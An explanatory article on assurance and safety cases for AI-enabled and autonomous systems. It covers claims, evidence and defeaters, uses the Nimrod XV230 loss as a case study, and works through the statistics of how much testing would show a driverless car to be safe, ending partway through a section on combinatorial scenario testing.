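# Assurance cases for AI-enabled systems: the evidence they need and how to structure it

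## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers write one when someone has to decide whether to let a system into service and a wrong decision could do serious harm, as with a reactor, a railway signalling system or a drug infusion pump. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and a regulator, military authority or customer reads it and makes the decision. A case whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe is also called a safety case, which is the older term, but the same form can be used for claims about security, reliability or ease of maintenance.

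The practice began in British heavy industry. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament put nuclear sites under a licensing regime, and operators had to explain to inspectors why their plant was safe. Offshore oil followed after explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and 1992 regulations made this a legal requirement. The early cases were long prose documents, and readers could easily lose track of which test supported which claim. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York began to draw the argument as a diagram, using what they called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis added methods for building and maintaining these diagrams. Users from industry and universities then agreed on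 a common standard, Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). The third version, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), comes from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network.

### The parts of a case

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and two partner bodies maintain a standard vocabulary for the field as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. The current edition of its first part, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case as a document or other work product that an outsider can audit and that makes "a convincing and sound argument" for a claim, based on tangible evidence and for a stated context. Each of these terms has its own definition, and they are easier to follow with the example of a robot that carries shelving units through a warehouse where people also walk.

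A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false. "The robot is safe" is too vague to qualify. ISO wants a clearly defined property, limits on its value, limits on the uncertainty about that value, and the period and conditions for which the claim holds. A usable version would be "In hall 2, over the next two years, the robot strikes a person less than once in 10,000 operating hours, with 95% confidence." The second part of the standard, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers the structure of a case and gives shorter examples, such as a memory board that fails less than 0.001 times a year.

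**Evidence** is the data behind the claim: results of tests, simulations, inspections and audits, and records from use. ISO attaches three pieces of information to every item: its scope, its uncertainty (including how credible the source is) and its assumptions. For a report on the robot's brakes, the scope might be dry concrete and loads up to 400 kilograms. The uncertainty would cover the error in measuring the stopping distance and the fact that the manufacturer ran the tests itself. An assumption might be that the robot's tyres are no more worn than those in the test.

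Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, recommends gathering evidence about both the finished product and how its makers developed it. It also recommends deliberately searching for evidence against the system by trying to make it misbehave. If testers find none, Dstl suspects that they did not look hard enough.

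The **argument** is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, including why 600 successful stops on a test track are relevant to hall 2. **Context** is the material a reader needs to understand the claim, such as definitions of terms, a description of the hall and a reference to the specification.

An **assumption** is a statement that the writer takes as true without supporting it within the assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a machine that detects workers with an infrared camera. The case assumes that a worker's body heat reaches the camera through whatever the worker is wearing. No camera supplier can guarantee that, so the assumption becomes a restriction on use, here a rule about clothing, which somebody at the warehouse has to enforce.

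The word "sound" in the definition has a strict meaning. ISO calls an argument valid only if true premises would make the conclusion true, and sound only if the premises are also true. Read literally, this would rule out any case that depends on testing, since 600 good stops do not guarantee the next one. The usual solution is to state the uncertainty in the claim itself, as "95% confidence" does above. The older wording of the standard, which Adler and Klaes cite, was less strict and described a reasoned artefact that supports the contention that the claim holds. There can still be doubt about the inference, the context or the evidence, and practitioners call any specific reason for doubt a defeater. ISO specifies the structure of a case but expressly sets no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a weak case can conform to the standard.

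### Test reports, checklists and certificates

A test report records what the testers did and what happened. Even a flawless report can have little bearing on the decision, for instance if every braking test took place on clean concrete but the hall has a wet patch by the loading door. In an assurance case, the report is one item of evidence, and the writer has to argue separately that the test conditions match the conditions of use.

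An assurance case differs more fundamentally from a checklist, which much of safety engineering relies on. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers rate how bad a function's failure would be, which determines its Safety Integrity Level. Tables then list measures for each level, such as reviews and tests, and an auditor checks that the developer applied them. Adler and Klaes object that the auditor can inspect every document on the list without seeing why those documents show that the system is safe. The committee that wrote the standard did that reasoning years earlier, and assumed, among other things, that safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that cuts the power. A robot that plans a way around a pedestrian doesn't fit that assumption, and the tables also have no entries for the steps in training a neural network.

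Two auditors using the same checklist will mostly reach the same result, and a developer can estimate the cost in advance. An assurance case depends far more on the skill of the person who reads it. A checklist is probably the better choice for a product that resembles the ones the committee had in mind when writing it. An assurance case is worth using, despite its drawbacks, when the product is so new that nobody has yet worked out what the checklist should contain.

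A certificate records the outcome of a decision, usually without the reasoning, and is fixed at the date of issue. ISO says the assurance case should begin at the earliest stage of development and be revised whenever the design, the surroundings or the use changes, until the system is retired. If the warehouse moves its robots to a hall with a ramp, a maintained case shows which claims depended on a level floor.

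### Tate's definition of a trustworthy system

Official documents about AI often call for "trustworthy" systems without a definition that anybody could test. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, offered one. David Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit body that does research for the US government. On his definition a system is trustworthy to the extent that:

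1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what it is supposed to do;
2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does not do undesirable things;
3. when it is paired with the people who are supposed to work with it, they dependably employ it correctly.

The first two parts can conflict. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charging point will hurt nobody, but it fails the first part completely.

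They also need different evidence. For the first part, testers can draw tasks from the developer's list of intended tasks, run them and count the successes. Nobody has a complete list of undesirable things, so evidence for the second part has to start with an analysis of what could go wrong, followed by tests in which engineers deliberately provoke those faults. Serious accidents should also be so rare that a test programme of normal length will contain none, even if the true rate is ten times too high. Records from operation, including near misses, are therefore important because they cover more hours and include situations the testers did not think of.

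The third part requires studying the people who use the system. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally requires its driver to take over at once after hours of boredom. Even if every component meets its specification, the car is untrustworthy, because people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to act. Engineering tests of the car alone will not reveal this problem. Developers need trials with the kind of people who will use the system, and preferably observations of them at work as well, since people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Tate adds that better training or a new screen layout after delivery generally cannot repair a bad division of labour between person and machine. Developers therefore need to gather evidence about users before the end of the project.

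A system with all three properties may still go unused, because the people who authorise its use have to know that it has them. Tate calls a system "assured" only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to permit its use in specified contexts. He compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. The confidence required depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding, so each decision involved in putting the system into service needs its own case.

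Whether an assurance case is convincing also depends on the reader. A vendor wants to know about liability, a regulator about compliance with the law, and the public may respond to something else. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. As Tate remarks, this was irrelevant to regulators, though it may well have influenced passengers.

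### Operating conditions and remaining risk

The state space of a system is the set of all situations and internal conditions it can be in. It grows very quickly with the number of variables. Suppose ten variables describe the warehouse robot and its surroundings: its speed, load, position and battery charge, the friction of the floor, the lighting, and the number, distance, direction and clothing of the people nearby. If each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. At one test per second, testing them all would take about 317 years.

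Developers respond by limiting where and when the system may work. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which the case is made. The term comes from automated driving, where it typically covers types of road, weather, time of day and speed. For the robot, the domain might be hall 2 with the lights on and the floor dry. Holding lighting and friction to one value each leaves 100 million combinations, or a little over three years of testing at the same rate. This is still too many, so testers have to choose a sample and argue that it represents the rest.

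A narrow domain makes the case easier to write but the robot less useful. It also requires proof that the robot stays inside the domain or stops safely when it receives an input from outside the domain (an out-of-scope input), such as a camera image taken after the lights have failed.

Machine learning makes the evidence harder to produce, because a trained model has no line-by-line specification to check and its behaviour may change abruptly between two tested situations. The assurance case therefore has to rely more on tests and operating records, and each additional situation requires more work.

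Some risk remains however good the engineering is. Adler and Klaes explain that under the European machinery standard EN ISO 12100, the designer first removes or limits the hazard itself, for example by fitting a weaker motor. The designer then adds protective devices, such as a sensor that stops the machine when a person comes close, and uses warnings and instructions last. ISO calls the risk that remains after these steps residual risk, and calls a risk tolerable if society, with its current values, accepts that level of risk in the given context. One robot on a six-week trial exposes people to far less risk than 5,000 robots that run for ten years, so Dstl expects more assurance, at greater cost, for systems that are used widely and for a long time.

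British law also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The classic statement of this rule is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The word "grossly" makes the test favour safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that a second sensor for all the robots in the warehouse costs £120,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £90,000 over its lifetime. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify the sensor. Under ALARP the company should almost certainly fit it, since the cost exceeds the benefit by only a third. If the price were £3 million, the company could reasonably decline. The law gives no fixed ratio at which disproportion becomes gross,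 so prices between those two are open to dispute.

Under ALARP, a case has to list the precautions the company considered and turned down, and explain why, even if the accident rate is low.

### A small case for a warehouse robot

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal and appears as a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a "solution", the notation's term for evidence. Adelard, a British safety consultancy that makes software for writing assurance cases, describes a solution as a reference to the evidence, such as a hardware reliability report. Context, assumptions and justifications are drawn at the side. *Syntax in YAML*, a manual page for writing GSN diagrams as text, lists two kinds of link, "supported by" and "in context of".

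The robot and all the figures in the outline below are invented for illustration, and indentation replaces the arrows. G stands for a goal, S for a strategy, Sn for a solution, C for context and A for an assumption.

```
G1  The robot is good enough to carry shelf units in hall 2
    C1  Hall 2: dry level floor, 10-30 °C, lights on, max. 1.5 m/s
    C2  "Good enough": agreed limits for wrong deliveries and injuries
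    S1  Argue separately over task, harm and correct use

    G2  It brings the right unit to the right station
        Sn1  Test: 2,000 deliveries, 1,994 correct
        Sn2  Operation: delivery log of an eight-week pilot

    G3  It does not injure people
        A1   Work clothing lets body heat reach the infrared camera
        Sn3  Test: 600 stops before a heated moving dummy, no contact
        Sn4  Analysis: effects of a failed brake, camera or battery
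        Sn5  Operation: near misses during the pilot

    G4  Staff in hall 2 use it correctly
        Sn6  Human factors: observation of 20 workers on normal shifts
        Sn7  Operation: each restart after an emergency stop, with cause
```

The other common form, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has three main kinds of box, with an argument box between a claim and whatever supports it. In the outline above, only their position on the page connects the 600 stops in Sn3 to goal G3. In CAE the writer would have to state the connection, perhaps as "To the camera, the heated dummy looks the same as a worker, and the 600 stops cover every speed and load in use." This helps a reviewer, who can challenge either half of that sentence.

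The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats the claim tree as a simplified version of GSN. ISO requires no particular notation, and the choice of notation matters less than writing the reasoning down.

A reviewer of this small case would soon find two problems under G3. First, 600 stops are far too few to support a claim about 10,000 operating hours (for driverless cars, the same problem means that enormous test distances are needed). Second, the dummy stood upright in every test, but warehouse workers kneel to pick things up. The developer could repeat the tests with a kneeling dummy or forbid kneeling in the aisles. Forbidding it would require no more track tests, but somebody would then have to show, under G4, that workers obey the rule at the end of a long shift.

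## The Nimrod aircraft and the safety case that missed its fault

The safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), contained much cruder errors than the warehouse robot's case, which missed that the test dummy never knelt. Its reviewers overlooked them, and 14 people later died in a fire that started in the area those errors concerned. The Nimrod had no AI, so its history shows how a safety case can fail even for a familiar kind of machine. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers the safety case at least as much as the fire.

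### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of a Harrier flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

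The fire began in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. A duct carrying hot air from the engines ran through it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) gives the duct's temperature as 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

Three separate design decisions together created the hazard. The manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. In about 1979, its successor company added a supplementary air-conditioning system that drew hot air from the duct, and in about 1989 the same company installed permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling. These dates come from the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling,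 with a leaking pipe coupling as the second possibility.

If he is right about the overflow, no part of the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that a relief valve on the No. 1 tank let out fuel, as designed, which could then run back along the fuselage and enter the bay through joints and seals. The duct was also working as designed. An engineer who calculated how often each component fails would therefore have missed the most likely cause of the accident, because finding it required asking where the fuel went after it left the valve.

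### Authors and reviewers

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005, ending about 18 months before the accident, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

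BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning not fully dealt with, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the duct, was both. According to the executive summary that Parallel Project Training reprints, BAE Systems deliberately concealed the scale of this unfinished work at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then graded H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have required further action.

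The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up in 2010 in response to the Review, lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protects the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for air conditioning |
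| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | About 30 couplings leaked in 1988; by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

The last row allows a rough check. If one leak in a million hours is the rate for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously all year. The estimate looks less absurd if it applies to each coupling, since an aircraft has many, but the Authority still considers it far too optimistic.

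A mechanic could have corrected the first, third and fourth of these errors, and any crew member could have corrected the second. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had worked on the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

### The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

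Haddon-Cave's explanation is that everyone involved already believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a matter of documenting what they thought they knew. An author who expects the aircraft to be safe looks for a document that supports each claim and stops after finding one. If a document says the bay has fire suppression, that matches what the author expects, so they see no reason to check the aircraft.

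Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had used the ageing aircraft more intensively since the late 1990s. There had also been warnings. Crews had seen fuel escape from the relief valve during refuelling, and in November 2004, when the safety case was almost finished, the hot-air duct of another Nimrod ruptured. Haddon-Cave calls this habit of accepting repeated faults the "normalization of deviance".

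He also thinks that the usual form of a safety case encourages the error. In Goal Structuring Notation, the top box states that the system is safe, and every box below it is meant to support that statement, so an unresolved hazard has no obvious place. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York, suggested that a case should instead argue that "the risks are controlled" and state where work remains to be done. Haddon-Cave went further and proposed the name "Risk Case". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists the new name among the four rejected.

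The assumption that the aircraft was safe does not explain every failure. A better notation would not have prevented the dishonesty of concealing open hazards or the negligence of signing off reports without reading them. Haddon-Cave addressed these problems more directly by also recommending that the armed forces write the cases themselves, keep them short and give the people who fly and repair the aircraft a major part in the work.

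### Leveson's criticism and the evidence on whether cases work

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on system safety, is more critical. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work. She also argues that because safety cases ask engineers to show that a system is safe, they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. Critics of the method often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* overstates Haddon-Cave's position when it says the Review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. He wrote that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, recommended that the ministry keep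 the method, and in 2017 called safety cases "invaluable".

The bias may also affect the reader of a case. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who reads a persuasive argument adopts its authors' mindset and stops acting as their opponent. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both regimes, and had seen no systematic bias. These replies rest on personal experience. They give some reason to think that safety cases are no worse than the alternatives, but do not show that either group of reviewers is free of bias.

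Better evidence is hard to find. Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means. For an assurance case, working could mean fewer accidents, a better design or a reviewer who finds more errors, and each would need a different study. Accidents are too rare to compare easily. Companies that write careful cases are probably careful in other ways too, so a good safety record would not show that the case was responsible.

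Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, take Leveson's objection seriously. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective and worth the cost either. In a 2020 talk, *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon was still looking for claims precise enough to test, five years after the first of several NASA papers on the subject.

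Researchers could test Leveson's claim about readers directly with an experiment on reviewers. They would plant errors like those in the Nimrod case in a set of documents, give half the reviewers a structured argument and the other half the same evidence without one, and count the errors each group finds. The experiment would not show whether the reviewers' findings change the finished system.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

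Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, tried to repair the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their approach keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but adds two stricter requirements for people who write assurance cases.

The first concerns logic. In an ordinary assurance case, the author may write that 600 good stops support the claim that a robot will not hit anyone, and leave the reader to judge how strong that support is. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be valid in ISO's strict sense, with premises that guarantee the conclusion, so the author must state any missing premise as a "side claim", such as that the conditions in the hall match those of the test. The doubt remains, but it is now stated in a specific claim that a reviewer can challenge. They allow steps that make a conclusion likely,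 rather than certain, only where there is no alternative.

The second demand is a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. Authors have to do this search themselves, and may also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. They answer each defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or record the doubt as a remaining risk that somebody has to accept. The finished case includes the defeaters and the answers, so a later reader can see which objections the authors considered.

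The aim is what *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) calls an indefeasible argument, meaning that the case's writers have searched so thoroughly that they do not expect new information to change the conclusion. Nobody can prove that a search was thorough enough, so in practice this sets a standard for the writers' effort and honesty.

The outline below is a reconstruction for illustration, built around the false statement that the Nimrod's duct was used only during engine start. C stands for a claim, D for a defeater and E for evidence.

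```
C1  In flight, the cross-feed duct cannot ignite fuel in the dry bay
    C2  Hot air flows through the duct only during engine start
    C3  Side claim: the duct has cooled before any fuel can reach it

    D1  Against C2: another system draws hot air from the duct in flight
        E1  Aircrew: the supplementary air conditioning does so routinely
        Result: D1 stands, C2 is false and C1 has lost its support
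```

C1 would follow if C2 and C3 were true, so a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would have approved the argument. The mistake is in a factual premise, and to find it someone has to think of D1 and then ask a person who has flown the aircraft.

The authors could then defend C1 by citing the insulation. The defeater would be that the insulation has gaps, which an inspection would confirm. They could instead drop C1 and argue that a suppression system would put out any fire, but an inspection of the bay would show that it has no such system. No supporting argument would then be left, and the only options would be to change the aircraft or its use, such as by shutting off the duct in flight, stopping refuelling in the air or fitting fire suppression.

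Assurance 2.0 would also have made the unfinished work harder to hide, because each open hazard would appear as an unanswered doubt. But it could not have stopped the project team from accepting H73 as a tolerable risk. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, therefore puts less weight on notation and tools. He expects the greatest improvement from changing the process so that engineers start early, concentrate on risk and look for ways the system may be unsafe.

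### A single probability for the whole case

A decision-maker would like to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Several researchers have proposed methods that calculate this probability from probabilities assigned to each item of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined such methods and found that some can give implausible results.

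Suppose the Nimrod safety case's authors had given each of three safeguards, the cold duct, the insulation and the fire suppression, a 1% chance of being absent or ineffective. If these chances were independent, the probability of all three failing together would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. In reality, none of the three protected the aircraft as the safety case described. The authors had not involved the people who used and maintained the aircraft, and multiplying the probabilities would have hidden this common cause of the errors.

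Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate probabilities only after reviewers have judged a case valid and sound, and that they use conservative methods. One such method adds up the doubts about the premises without assuming they are independent. With 20 premises at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 20 × 5%, or 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the conclusion is zero. Assuming independence would give 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, for the same case.

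Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims and recommend them only for comparison, which narrows the dispute. An engineer might use them to decide whether inspecting the duct again or reviewing the leak records again would reduce the doubt more. For the overall decision, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) combines four assessments: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case has stood up to objections and which risks remain.

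### Software that drafts or attacks a case

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby expected software to help construct cases and counter-cases and search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies answer set programming to Assurance 2.0 cases. In this technique, a program works out what follows from written rules and facts, which can help find contradictions and unsupported conclusions in a large case. Such a program would find nothing wrong with C1, C2 and C3 in the outline above until somebody entered D1.

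A language model that drafts a safety case from existing documents could easily repeat the Nimrod error. If one of the documents states that the bay has fire suppression, the model will probably include that statement, and its fluent prose may make reviewers less likely to check it. The model is likely to be more useful for finding objections to the safety case. If prompted for reasons why C2 might be false, it could suggest that another system uses the duct in flight, but an engineer would still have to ask the crew.

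## How much testing would show that a driverless car is safe

Thirty years of flying persuaded people that the Nimrod was safe, but how much an operating record can show depends on how rare the feared event is. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. By then, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, and developers were presenting test-driving data to Congress.

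The benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, where 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers would have caused 0.014 deaths on average over Google's 1.3 million miles. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without a death, so Google's clean record was almost no evidence of how often its cars would cause deaths.

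### The failure-free distance

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of causing a death on every mile it drives. The chance that it drives one mile without causing a death is 1 − r, and the chance that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − r)^n. When r is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

A clean record is persuasive if a car with the death rate r would rarely achieve it. The confidence level C sets how rarely. At 95% confidence, a car that is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark may pass the test only 5% of the time. The required distance follows from setting the chance of a clean record equal to 1 − C:

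```
e^(-rn) = 1 - C
n = -ln(1 - C) / r

With C = 0.95 and r = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:
n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles
```

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

In the formula, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing at 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in N miles or hours takes about 3N miles or hours without the event. The warehouse robot that was supposed to strike a person less than once in 10,000 operating hours would need about 30,000 hours without a strike.

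The 95% confidence level means that if 100 car models were all exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about five would pass the test. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Many cars that are safer than human drivers would also fail. A car twice as safe as a human driver has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Testing can continue after a death, but reaching the same confidence then takes about 435 million miles in total, or about 578 million after two deaths.

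Injuries and crashes are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by Kalra and Paddock's calculation a test needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. The crash rate can substitute for the death rate only if driverless cars have the same ratio of crashes to deaths as human drivers. That ratio could be higher for a car that brakes abruptly and often has minor rear-end collisions, and lower for one that parks perfectly but fails to detect people walking along unlit roads.

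### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

The 275 million miles only show that the death rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate takes far more miles, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. If the car is as safe as a human driver, that will take 8.8 billion miles.

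Showing that the car is safer than human drivers is harder still. If it is 20% safer, its true rate is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers. A test of 5 billion miles would detect this difference only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would need just over 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars 518 years. About 99 people would die during such a test. If the car were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

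| What the test should establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no events during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

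Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended adding evidence from simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and having regulators revise their rules as results came in. Ten years later, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) considered the question unresolved, although Waymo's driverless taxis had by then driven many times further than Google's early fleet.

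By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving, which is more than the 8.8 billion in the table. But a simulated mile counts in the formula only if it is as likely as a real one to expose a fatal fault. A simulator contains the road users and weather that its programmers thought of. If it gives the car's planning software a ready-made list of nearby objects, it doesn't test the camera system.

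### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that each mile is independent of every other. But all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car misjudges a newly painted junction, the others probably will too. A thousand trips through that junction provide much less information than a thousand trips through different ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the same model. They concede that it may not strictly hold, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical situations. Statisticians have since tried to do without the assumption, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites two papers on judging software from tests that may be correlated.

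The test miles must also resemble the driving that customers will do. For example, 275 million miles on dry suburban streets would not show that a car is safe on mountain roads in winter.

Finally, the formula assumes that neither the car nor the roads change during the test. The benchmark, the American death rate, also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A car shown after 12.5 years of testing to match the drivers of 2013 might still be worse than drivers at the end of the test. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, and say that a more realistic analysis would require even more miles.

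### Failure rates of one in a billion

Engineers knew about this problem long before driverless cars. Aircraft flight controls and similar systems traditionally have to achieve a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to confirm this by testing. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

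Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One was a "reliability growth model". Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue, and the model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault because each remaining fault is rarer than the one before.

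The other shortcut was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and each version fails once in a thousand hours, all three should fail together only once in a billion hours, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm this independence at such low rates. The same multiplication would have given a falsely reassuring figure for the Nimrod's three safeguards.

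Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached the same conclusion about testing in the same year and called such requirements "ultra-high". A rule of thumb in their field is that a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, if the person judging it starts with no opinion about its failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely.

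Human drivers have a death rate of about 2.7 per 10 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once per 10 million hours. Testing whether a car matches the average driver is therefore slightly easier than testing for ultra-reliability, which they declared infeasible. Some developers aim for a car 100 or 1,000 times as safe as the average driver, and confirming a 100-fold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

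### A million combinations, covered in pairs

The mileage formula ignores everything engineers know about how a car works and what makes driving difficult. Instead of waiting for a cyclist to appear in fog, testers can arrange it. They might describe a traffic scene by ten factors:

- the weather, the light, the type of road and the condition of its surface
- the car's speed and the density of the traffic
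- the type of the nearest road user, its distance, its direction and whatever partly hides it

If a scene is described by ten factors and each has four possible values, such as clear, rain, fog and snow for the weather, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible scenes. At ten minutes per scene, running them all on one test track would take about 20 years of nonstop testing.

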